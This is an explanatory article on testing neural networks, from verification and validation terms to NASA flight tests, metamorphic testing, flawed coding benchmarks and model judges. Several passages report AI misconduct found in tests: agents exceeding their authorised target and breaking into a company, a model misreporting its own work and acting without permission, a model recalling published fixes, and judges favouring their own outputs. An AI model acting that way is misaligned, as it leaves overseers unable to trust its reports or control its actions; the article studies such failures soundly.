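# Testing neural networks: why it is the most common form of verification and validation, and what it misses

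## Verification, validation and testing

Testing software means running it on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. It is one way to do verification and validation, the checks that engineers make before they rely on a system. Verification checks that the system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. Engineers developed both ideas, and most testing methods, for programs that people write line by line. Neural networks, the systems behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, instead learn most of their behaviour from examples, and their developers adapted the methods of software testing.

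### Two questions

Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, distinguished verification ("Are we building the product right?") from validation ("Are we building the right product?") in wording that textbooks still repeat. *Verification (glossary)*, in the online systems engineering handbook SEBoK, gives a more formal ISO definition that amounts to confirming by objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements.

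A product can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose a post office orders a program to read handwritten digits in postcodes, and the contract requires 98% accuracy on scanned digits. The program reaches 98.5%, so it passes verification. But if a postcode has five digits and errors on each digit are independent, the program misreads about 7% of whole codes (1 − 0.985⁵), so it may still be the wrong product for the post office.

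*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, reports that the travel company Booking.com put 150 models into production and found that better model performance often brought no gain in business value. One reason was that the developers measured a stand-in, such as clicks, that did not lead to the outcome the company wanted.

Testing can be used for either verification or validation. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) follows a standard textbook division. It classifies tests of single components, combined components and the whole system as verification, because each compares the software with a specification. It classifies acceptance testing, in which actual users try the system, as validation.

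### The other meaning of "validation"

Machine-learning developers use "validation" differently, which has worried at least one regulator. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the agency acknowledged that AI developers use the word for "data curation or model tuning", which happens alongside training and helps to select a model. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the agency uses the word to mean confirming that a product can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use. A developer who writes "we validated the model" may therefore mean only that the team used spare data to choose between versions, while a regulator could take it to mean that the device meets the requirements for use with patients.

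People who build these systems also disagree about what validation means. *Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective* (2023) describes the typical machine-learning practice, in which developers train on one part of their data and score predictions on the rest, the "validation set". Its literature review also found significant inconsistencies in how researchers understand model validation. Most of the practitioners in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) mentioned another usage, in which data-driven companies validate a system by measuring whether it changed their key metrics, typically with an A/B test that gives some users the new version and others the old one. This is fairly close to Boehm's question about the right product, unlike scoring on a validation set, where the data may look nothing like what users will enter.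 The US standards institute NIST has invited comments on how people define testing, evaluation, validation and verification for AI, so the definitions are still unsettled.

### Where testing sits among other checks

Engineers can check a system without running it. NASA lists analysis, review and inspection alongside testing as ways to verify software. Some sources count these as testing too. UC Irvine's lecture notes, *Lifecycle Verification & Validation*, use "nonexecution-based testing" for reviews and static analysis (examining code or other descriptions of the software without executing them). Zeil's *Verification and Validation* defines testing more narrowly, as executing a program with selected data to uncover bugs, and calls it the most familiar form of verification and validation. The narrower definition is more useful because it specifies what the evidence consists of.

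The international standards bodies draw the line in much the same place. Their general standard on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, contains a hierarchy of checks, and a draft specification for AI systems, DTS 42119-3, builds on it. In the draft, ISO/IEC (2025) put testing on one side. On the other side they put "V&V analysis", which "complements but does not involve testing" and has three branches:

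- Formal methods use mathematics to establish that a system has a stated property, in the best case for every input in a given set.
- Simulation puts the system in an artificial environment, such as a virtual street for a self-driving car.
- Evaluation covers statistical analysis, benchmarking and attempts to explain a model's outputs.

The categories in this scheme overlap in practice. The draft's examples of evaluation include "user acceptance testing", and benchmarking a digit classifier means running it on chosen images and counting the right answers, which is testing under Zeil's definition. Simulation also involves testing, since somebody runs a car's software on a simulated street and checks whether it hits anything. The simulation supplies inputs that would be dangerous or expensive to arrange on a real street. Formal methods differ most from the other branches, because a proof can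 cover inputs that nobody has run.

The draft is not yet a published standard. National members voted on a final version between July and September 2025, and in October it went back to committee. ISO and IEC registered a second final draft, DTS 42119-3.2 (ISO/IEC, 2026), for formal approval on 6 February 2026. This draft may differ in detail from the 2025 text. In August, the American standards institute's web store still listed it as the most recent version. The companion volume on testing, TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), has been valid since 3 November 2025. It applies the 29119 series to AI systems and bases the choice of test techniques on each system's risks.

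### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. The post office's digit reader is a small example. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, given as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Its output is ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the program reports the digit with the highest score.

Between input and output stand layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that come from the layer before and computes

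$$z = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b$$

The multipliers $w_i$ are the neuron's weights and $b$ is its bias. Neurons in the layers between input and output then apply an activation function, which commonly returns $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without activation functions, the network would reduce to one weighted sum per output, however many layers it had. With a single middle layer of 100 neurons, the digit reader has 784 × 100 weights and 100 biases in that layer, then 100 × 10 weights and 10 biases in the output layer. This small network therefore has 79,510 adjustable values, while large language models have billions.

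Nobody sets these values by hand. The developers collect images that people have labelled with the right digit, and start the network with random weights. A formula called the loss, $\ell$, measures how far the network's scores are from the label, and a training algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes over the data the algorithm has found weights that make the average loss small:

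$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label and $f_w$ the network with weights $w$. The sum runs over only the $n$ training images, so training rewards correct answers on those images. The developers hope that the resulting function also works on other images.

Before training a network, developers set aside some labelled examples as a held-out test set. If the network correctly reads 9,850 of 10,000 test images of digits, its estimated accuracy on new images is 98.5%. The same count on the training images would be much weaker evidence of that accuracy, because a network with enough weights can fit the peculiarities of those images, including ones that have nothing to do with digits.

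Developers usually set aside a further portion of the data, the validation set, and use it to choose settings such as the number of neurons. If they try fifty versions and keep the one with the best validation score, that score is partly luck, so they need data that played no part in the choice. *BPMN4sML* (2022), a work on modelling machine-learning workflows, describes this routine and calls the untouched portion the "verification dataset", which adds to the confusion over names. The resulting estimate also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution and that the system will meet the same conditions in use. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) points out that machine learning classically makes this assumption and that real applications often break it.

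### One test in four steps

An accuracy figure is a tally of single tests, and a single test of the digit reader goes like this.

1. **Choose an input.** The tester picks a scan of a handwritten 7 with a short bar across its stem, as many Europeans write it.
2. **Run the system.** The program crops and shrinks the scan, passes the 784 numbers to the network and gets ten scores. The 2 has the highest score and the 7 comes next, so the program reports a 2.
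3. **Consult the oracle.** A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right: a label, a rule, a second system or a person. Here it is the label "7" that somebody attached to the scan.
4. **Record the verdict.** The output and the label disagree. The tester records a failure, together with the image and the version of the weights, so that a colleague can repeat the run.

People choose the inputs in a held-out test set when they decide whose handwriting to collect, which is easy to forget when a computer gets through 10,000 images in moments. A tester who draws images at random from the mail can estimate how often the program errs there. A tester who looks for sevens with a bar through them will probably find errors sooner, but the failure rate on those images does not estimate the program's error rate on the mail as a whole.

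Running a test is simple for this program because its weights are fixed, so the same image always gets the same scores. ISO/IEC list non-deterministic outputs among the complications of AI systems. If a system can give different outputs for the same input, passing a test once is only weak evidence that it will pass again.

Labelled data also makes the oracle, the source of correct answers, unusually easy to obtain. For many tasks nobody has the right answer to hand, and finding an oracle becomes the hard part of the test. Labels can still be wrong: if the person who labelled the scans mistook a hurriedly written 7 for a 1, a network that reads it correctly is marked wrong.

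In ordinary software, one wrong answer is normally enough for a bug report. But the post office's contract allows errors on 2% of digits, so misreading one barred 7 doesn't breach it. Someone has to decide whether that error is acceptable to the post office or a sign of a problem that needs fixing.

### Two kinds of fault

A failure is an instance of the system doing something wrong, and a fault is the defect that causes it. Testing reveals failures, and the developers then have to find the fault. For the barred 7, they could find either of two quite different faults.

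The cause might be a bug in the code around the network. Suppose the routine that crops the scan cuts off the top few rows of pixels, which contain the upper stroke of the 7. A programmer can look at the image after each stage of processing, see where the stroke disappears, and find the line of code with the wrong number. After correcting it, they can also explain why the stroke will no longer disappear from this scan or others like it.

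Suppose instead that the cropping works and the program does every multiplication correctly, but the training images happened to include almost no barred sevens. The training algorithm settled on weights that suit the images it had, and on a barred 7 those weights give the highest score to the 2. The code runs exactly as written but computes the wrong function. *Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective* makes a similar distinction, noting that checking the correctness of a computation does not by itself guarantee a useful model. Houben and colleagues count failure to generalise beyond the training data among "model-inherent" shortcomings.

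A learned fault of this sort cannot be traced to a faulty line of code. The code that ran multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, and it reads an unbarred 7 correctly. The fault lies in the 79,510 values, and no single one of them is wrong in a way that a reviewer could recognise. A reviewer can compare a line of ordinary code with the purpose its author states, but the requirements for a digit reader specify which digit should come out, not what each weight should be. Many weights also contribute to the scores of many different images, so if a developer adjusts a few of them until this 2 becomes a 7, the scores of other digits change too. To fix the fault, developers usually collect barred sevens and train the network again. This produces a new set of values, so they have to rerun the whole test set in case the new network misreads digits that the old one got right.

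The fault arguably lies partly in the training data. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, contrasts traditional testing, which covers code, with machine-learning testing, which covers both data and code. Looking at the data is often the right first step. But every training set lacks something, and the shortage of barred sevens stood out as a defect only after the network had failed on one.

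The two kinds of fault can also mix. If a bug in the training program pairs some images with the wrong labels, the weights may be faulty even though the code that the post office installs has no bugs. The faulty line is in a program that finished running before the product shipped. Training can also hide a bug. If the cropping routine cuts the top off every image, in training as well as in use, the network will fit itself to cropped digits and may read most of them well. The held-out images pass through the same routine, so the measured accuracy may look good despite the bug.

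## Why testing is the most common form of verification and validation

Engineers mostly check a neural network by running it and observing what it does, though they could also study its weights, prove properties of it or ask experts to review it.

### What researchers report doing

Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems*, narrowed 1,164 papers down to 90. Each of the 90 described a practical AI system, such as a service robot, and how its makers had validated it. The reviewers sorted the methods into four groups:

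- In a trial, people run the finished system in the place where it will work, or in a close copy of that place. 42 papers relied on trials alone.
- Simulation was the only method in 20 papers.
- Model-centred validation looks at the learned model by itself, usually by scoring it on held-out data. 13 papers relied on this alone.
- Expert opinion comes from outsiders who know the field, such as the fire officers whom one team interviewed about a tool for managing emergency resources. Two papers relied on this alone.

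The other 13 papers combined methods, and every combination included a trial. Trials, simulations and scoring on held-out data are all forms of testing, so 88 of the 90 papers used at least some testing.

That number probably overstates testing's lead. The search terms required "validation" together with "verification", "testing" or "V-model", which favours papers about tests. The reviewers also left verification out of scope, so a paper that only proved a property of a network was unlikely to be included. The counts are therefore better evidence of which tests researchers choose than of how testing compares with proof. They also can't show how many systems went unchecked, because the reviewers excluded papers without any validation.

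The evidence is also fairly old and mostly academic. The last search ran in March 2020, before chatbots came into wide use, and only three of the 90 papers described a system in active industrial use. Myllyaho and colleagues warn that their numbers don't necessarily reflect industrial practice. They suspect that trials are common in industry, though, because trials resemble the alpha and beta tests that software companies already run on early versions of their products.

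The count may be too low because the papers did not mention unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time, or regression tests, which repeat old tests after a change. The reviewers think the researchers probably ran some of these tests but did not consider them important enough to mention when writing about validating the whole system.

### Why engineers choose tests

A tester doesn't need to understand how the system works inside. *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) describes a test environment with three parts: a generator that supplies inputs, the system itself, and an oracle that gives a verdict on each output. Someone testing the post office's digit reader this way can feed it scans and check the digits without knowing what any of its 79,510 parameters does. The tester can reuse the same scans on a retrained version, or on a competitor's network whose weights the post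 office may never see.

A test can cover the whole system, including the people who use it. Myllyaho and colleagues consider this the chief advantage of trials in real settings, which can reveal problems with sensors, usability and communication between components. One of their examples is a service robot for an elderly care centre. The developers first checked in a laboratory that the robot could enter a room, approach a person and recognise them. In later trials the robot displayed "touch me", and people touched it all over instead of on its screen. Analysing the robot's software would probably not have predicted this, since the software did what its programmers intended.

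Computers can run many tests without supervision, so these tests are easy to repeat. OpenAI's safety overview for the model GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests that try the model against old jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers have forbidden. The company also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming, in which software attacks the model to look for weaknesses. Trials with people are harder to scale up. Another team in the review tested a game that screens children for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder by comparing its predictions with medical diagnoses. The trial included too few children for full confidence in the result, which Myllyaho and colleagues list as a common drawback of careful trials.

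Testers can also start with an incomplete specification. To prove that a program is correct, someone must first define correct behavior for every input the proof covers, whereas a tester only has to know what should happen on the inputs being tested. Few banks could write a complete rule for good lending decisions, but a tester can still check individual cases. For example, Myllyaho and colleagues suggest that a lending program should probably never approve an applicant with no income or assets. Likewise, a robot should probably always stop when its sensors indicate a steep slope ahead, however much it has adapted to its surroundings.

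A failed test gives developers the input and the wrong output, and they can run the same case again after a repair. Developers can also turn real-world failures into tests. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes a new test informed by the break-in. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

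Finally, regulators and customers accept test results as evidence. In civil aviation the main guidance on software is DO-178C, under which developers test airborne software against its requirements as part of their case for certification. NASA's guide to checking neural networks in aircraft, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), lists the version current at the time, DO-178B, beside NASA's own standards as guidance for showing that airborne software meets airworthiness requirements. The guide also includes tests of how the aircraft's controls respond to inputs of different frequencies, because military specifications set limits for stability.

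NASA's draft rules at the time also gave testing a formal place in acceptance. They required crewed missions, and any programme costing more than $100 million, to be checked by an organisation that was neither the developer nor the buyer. That organisation could run the official acceptance tests itself. An outsider can run tests without knowing the design as well as the developers do, but most kinds of analysis are harder to do without that knowledge.

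### How NASA tested a neural network for flight

Mackall and colleagues were preparing for an experimental F-15 fighter jet whose flight-control software contained two neural networks. Engineers trained one network before the flight and then fixed its weights. It used quantities such as speed, altitude and the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air to estimate 26 numbers that describe how the aircraft responds to its controls and to changes in its motion. The other kept learning during the flight so that the software could compensate for damage such as a stuck rudder.

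The guide deals mainly with pre-trained networks. Because the weights of such a network are fixed, engineers can work out the expected result of a test in advance and compare it with the actual result. Mackall and colleagues concluded that they could test it in the traditional way, which is how neural networks came to be tested with the methods used for ordinary software. They left networks that learn in flight largely to further research, because those networks' weights could change after any test.

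Their checks include both tests and analysis:

| Check | What the engineers do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test data | Compare the network's outputs with known answers that played no part in training | Test |
| Unit tests | Run separate pieces of the network's code | Test |
| Failure modes | Make inputs fail and see whether the system still performs within its requirements | Test |
| Timing | Measure whether the flight computer keeps up in the worst case | Test |
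| Piloted evaluation | Have a pilot fly under normal conditions and with failures | Test |
| Sensitivity | Calculate how quickly outputs change as inputs change, and look for sudden jumps | Analysis |
| Scaling and conditioning | Examine whether inputs of very different sizes could hide an error | Analysis |
| Stability proof | Show mathematically that the learning process settles down | Proof |

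Engineers ran the tests on four testbeds. The first and cheapest was a simulation on an ordinary workstation, where they could repeat functional and regression tests as often as they liked. The second and third were simulators with increasing amounts of real flight hardware, and the fourth was the aircraft. Engineers did as much as possible on the cheaper testbeds and moved to the next one only after significant testing on the one before. They needed the later testbeds because some faults, such as a slow connection between computers, appear only with the real equipment.

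Analysis could catch problems that do not show up in a test score. Mackall and colleagues warn that when one input to the network ranges from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 100,000, the computed error can be zero even though the true error is not, which leads engineers to believe that training has succeeded. The remedy is to examine how the software scales its inputs rather than run more tests scored in the same way.

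Some of the analysis still depended on running the network. The guide classes the output range check as mathematical analysis, but engineers do it by listing the network's outputs and comparing them with valid ranges, and the guide lists the same check again under testing. To calculate sensitivity, they divide the change in output by the change in input, which they can measure by running the network at two neighbouring points.

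The stability proof was different in kind. The team planned to use a Lyapunov function, which works rather like a measure of energy. If $x_k$ is the state of the learning process at step $k$ and $x^*$ is the state where it should come to rest, the function $V$ must satisfy

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) < 0 \ \text{ everywhere else}$$

Because $V$ falls at every step and reaches zero only at $x^*$, the process cannot diverge or cycle forever. (The full conditions also require $V$ to be smooth and to grow without limit far from $x^*$.) Finding such a function proves that the process settles from every starting state in the stated domain, including states that nobody has tried. But the proof establishes only that learning settles, and a network could settle on poor estimates.

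The guide prints part of the data for the pre-trained network, which shows how closely test data can resemble training data. At one speed and angle of attack, the right answers in the training set are 0.000371 for a sideslip angle of 2° and 0.00093 for 5°. The test set uses 3.5°, halfway between them, and its right answer is 0.00065, the average of the two training answers. The other printed test points also lie between training points or on the edge of their range, and their answers are close to what interpolation would give.

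This was a reasonable way to test whether the network behaved smoothly between the points it had learned. But both sets came from a simulation of the aircraft. If the simulation was wrong about the real F-15 at 3.5°, the network could reproduce the mistake and still pass the test.

In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) judged testing on data similar to the training data adequate for accepting a neural network in most instances, but insufficient for certifying complex systems on which safety or a mission depends. They thought such systems, including flight controllers and nuclear reactor controllers, needed checks as rigorous as those for ordinary programs. Networks that keep learning in use made the problem worse, because traditional methods did not allow for a system that changes after its release. Several experimental methods were emerging,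 but none had become dominant.

The distinction still seems sensible. The post office can tolerate a digit reader that occasionally sends a letter to the wrong town, but for a reactor controller, the rare conditions that matter most may be absent from both the training data and the test data.

### Is there an alternative to testing?

Taylor and colleagues wanted more rigorous methods than testing. Sifakis doubts that any are available for neural networks and writes that their validation "can therefore only be empirical".

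Sifakis distinguishes testing from verification, by which he means reasoning about a model of the system's whole behaviour. Verification can establish a universal claim, such as that every state of a system is safe. Testing can refute that claim by finding one unsafe state, but it can establish the claim only if the testers can try every case. To verify a neural network, engineers would first need a usable mathematical model of what it does. Sifakis accepts that they could extract one in theory, since they know the network's structure and the function each neuron computes, but he argues that the activation functions and the network's complexity prevent this in practice. He concludes that engineers can currently use only black-box testing, which relies on inputs and outputs alone.

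In the digit reader, for example, each of the 100 middle neurons either passes on its weighted sum or returns zero. For any one pattern of active and inactive neurons, the ten scores follow simple linear formulas, but there could be as many as $2^{100}$ patterns, far too many to write out.

Researchers in formal verification dispute Sifakis's conclusion. They have proved narrow properties of particular networks by working directly from the weights, although the computation required can rise steeply with the size of the network. Proving that a slight change in brightness never makes a network classify a particular image of a 7 as a 2 doesn't require a readable account of everything the network does. Sifakis's argument is stronger against fully understanding a large network than against proving single properties of it.

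His conclusion holds up better for the requirement the post office cares about most, which is that the program reads handwriting correctly. Proving this would require a mathematical definition of every shape that counts as a 7. Without one, the post office has to test the program on labelled scans. Large language models present the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody has a formula for an honest answer or a well-judged action.

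### A release that OpenAI stopped after tests

Testing is most conclusive when a system fails, since even a few failures can show that it breaks a requirement. OpenAI acted on such results in September 2026. It had planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

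Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas, citing an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

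The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, so a test of ability alone would have favoured the release. Jain described a trade-off between two qualities developers want in a model, staying within the limits users set and continuing to work when it meets an obstacle. OpenAI needed separate tests for these qualities to see that one had improved while the other had declined. It also needed the earlier model's results, since a deception score is hard to interpret without a comparison.

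The decision also depended on OpenAI, which designed the tests, chose the standard that the model had to reach and kept to it at some commercial cost. Mint calls this rare for a major AI developer. The failed tests did not show what had caused the decline. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause while it continued to refine the underlying model. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

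## Deciding whether an output is wrong

Every test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is wrong. OpenAI's tests could count against GPT-6.1 Astra only because someone could tell a truthful report of the model's work from a false one. Without an oracle, a tester can run a system on a million inputs and learn little more than whether it crashed.

Software engineers call the difficulty of finding an oracle the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker described it in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), where she called a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if working out the right output is too hard in practice. People often write such programs because they don't know the answer, as when an astronomer wants to calculate where a comet will be in ten years. Weyuker suggested comparing the output with that of a second program written independently for the same task, trying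 simple inputs with answers the tester can work out, and rejecting plainly implausible outputs. Testers of neural networks still use versions of all three methods.

Neural networks often have this problem because of the tasks people build them for. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers usually turn to machine learning for tasks that are hard to write down as a procedure, such as recognising objects in images or understanding language. Almost anyone can recognise a 7 without being able to define one, so the most common oracle for a neural network is a person.

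### Human labels

Labels work well for digits because people rarely disagree about them, but on harder tasks even experts often disagree. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare pieces of work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, from 44 occupations. Each comparison was between one piece by a person and one by an AI model, and the graders didn't know which was which. They spent more than an hour on each comparison on average. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, if a tie against a clear preference counts as half an agreement.

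A single expert's verdict is therefore a weak oracle for this kind of work. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine gradings per task for each model, which makes the average steadier. But averaging can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share, and the extra gradings multiply the cost. Labels also exist only for inputs that somebody had time to label, and new letters arrive at the post office without them.

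### Metamorphic relations

A tester who doesn't know the right output for either of two inputs may still know how one output should differ from the other. A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applies the idea to driving networks, gives the general form:

$$p(f_I(x)) = f_O(p(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Here $p$ is the program, $f_I$ is a change to the input and $f_O$ is the change that should follow in the output. For a program that computes sines, both changes can be sign reversals, since $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$. The tester can then find an error by comparing the outputs for 0.7 and −0.7, without knowing the sine of 0.7. But a program that returned zero for every input would also pass, so passing doesn't show that the program is correct.

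Now take a network that turns the image from a car's camera into a steering angle. If a tester adds rain to the image, the road hasn't moved, so the angle should change little. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, built an early testing tool around relations like this one. They did not require identical angles, because a driver can safely steer at slightly different angles on the same stretch of road. Instead they based the tolerance on the errors that the network already made on the original images:

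$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}_{orig} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{oi})^2$$

The human label for original image $i$ is $\hat\theta_i$. The network's angle is $\theta_{oi}$ on the original image and $\theta_{ti}$ on the altered one, and the tester chooses $\lambda$. This differs slightly from the general form because it compares the network's angle on the altered image with the human label instead of with its angle on the original. The tester still needs one label per original image but can reuse it for every altered copy.

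Suppose the label is 0, for straight ahead. Tian and colleagues divided steering angles by 25 degrees, the largest in their data, and one of their networks, Chauffeur, had a mean squared error of 0.06. If that error is in the same units, $\lambda = 5$ gives a limit of 0.30. A network that steers 16 degrees to the left in the rain has a squared error of (16/25)² = 0.41 and fails. One that steers 10 degrees to the left has a squared error of 0.16 and passes, although few passengers would accept that error. The test is also more lenient for less accurate networks. It allows Chauffeur an error of about 14 degrees, but allows Epoch, which has a mean squared error of 0.10, about 18 degrees.

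Sometimes the relation is wrong. If the tester rotates the image by 30 degrees, the right steering angle depends on what the rotated image shows, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the original label may no longer apply. The rain relation is also wrong for some outputs. The networks in *DeepTest* only steered, but a network that controlled speed should slow down in heavy rain, and requiring its output to stay the same would count slowing down as a failure.

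Tian and colleagues tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a contest run by Udacity, an online school. They made simple changes to the images, such as blurring, brightening or shifting them, and used Photoshop filters to add rain and fog. A search program also combined simple changes. With $\lambda = 5$, the tool reported 6,339 failures:

| Change to the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
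|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combined changes | 89 | 65 | 666 |
| Simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 |

Nearly two thirds of the total came from one network in fog, and these failures may well reflect a single learned fault that showed up thousands of times. The total also depends heavily on the tolerance. For rain, the tool reported 6,133 failures at $\lambda = 1$ but only 63 at $\lambda = 10$. Comparing networks and conditions is therefore more informative than the total.

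Tian and colleagues checked the reports by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. They were evaluating their own tool, and they looked only at images it had flagged, so they could not find failures that the tolerance had let through. They may also have missed others because, for simple changes, they counted failures only if the average error stayed close to that on the original images. This rule excludes large rotations, where the relation is wrong. But the average error alone can't distinguish a bad relation from a bad network, so the rule would also exclude a change in brightness that a human driver would barely notice, if it made the network steer badly on every image.

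Later tools were designed to make the altered images more realistic. *DeepRoad* used a neural network to generate scenes in different weather. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) reports that these images are better than those from *DeepTest* but require training another network first. That generating network can also make mistakes. If it covers the only lane marking with snow, a change in steering may be reasonable.

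### Comparing several networks

Differential testing uses Weyuker's idea of a second program. The tester gives several networks the same input and looks for disagreements, which requires no labels. A tool called DeepXplore automatically searches for inputs that cause disagreements. Differential testing would probably have exposed many of Rambo's failures in fog, since the other two networks failed there far less often. A disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong, so a person usually has to look at the image.

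Comparing networks' outputs cannot detect errors that the networks share. Suppose the post office runs three digit readers and each misreads 1.5% of digits. If their errors were independent, all three would misread the same digit only about three times in a million (0.015³). But if all three learned from the same images, which included almost no barred sevens, they could easily all read a barred 7 as a 2. Starting each network from different random weights wouldn't add barred sevens to the training images. Agreement between networks is stronger evidence that an output is right when their developers used different data, though even separate collections can leave out the same rare cases.

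### Rules on the output

Some outputs are wrong whatever the input was. The post office can check every postcode its program reads against a directory and reject codes that don't exist. This catches some misread codes without labels, but it misses every error that turns one real code into another.

*A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter version for systems that act, known as a safety shield. The shield checks each action the network proposes against written safety rules and replaces any action that breaks one. A tester could use the same rules as an oracle and record a failure each time the shield replaces an action. The tester could not tell from these rules whether a permitted action was useful, because a robot that never moved would satisfy most of them.

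Rules seem especially promising for programs that AI models write, because a tester can run the program and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard measure of coding ability, contains 500 problems from real Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct only if it passes tests that the model never sees. The people who repaired the original software wrote these tests, and three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024.

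OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed.
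- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description didn't mention. The original developers of one fix had repaired three problems at once, but the description covered only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

These percentages don't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI audited ones that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set, and did not examine the problems outside its sample. That is still enough to distort comparisons between models that score around 80%.

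Flawed tests can also favor a model that has seen the published fix over an equally good programmer who has not. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the software's developers had added this parameter in a later release.

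OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found 27.4% of the set's 731 public problems broken, while human engineers put the share at 34.1%. Some tests were again too strict. Others were too weak and let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the most common flaw in 9.4% of the problems. Overly strict tests understate a model's ability and weak tests overstate it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

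### Models as judges

Language model outputs are often too varied to check with a fixed rule and too numerous for people to grade, so developers use another model to judge them. Researchers usually check the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts.

Patwardhan and colleagues built a judge from OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare the work in *GDPval*. It agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with one another. Agreement was lower on the work of capable OpenAI models, which they connect with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. But the experts also agreed less with each other about the output of more capable models, which may explain part of the drop. A bias towards one company's models would matter more than the five-point gap, because it would not even out over many comparisons as random disagreements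 tend to.

A judge can also agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used a GPT-5.5 judge to compare research reports written by AI systems. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, compared with 58% agreement between experts. The comparison used only ten pairs of reports and 50 human judgments, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge was 54% to 80%.

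Raw agreement is hard to interpret when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). For this reason researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human annotators, whose average kappa with one another was 0.801. Several models came close to that figure, and GPT-4.5 reached 0.806.

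*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also found human-level agreement. Its judges matched the combined labels of five experts in 89% of cases on whether an answer showed memorisation (kappa 0.77) and in 92% on validity (kappa 0.82). On a five-level score for structure, they matched exactly in only 66.7% of cases, though nearly all the other scores were one level off.

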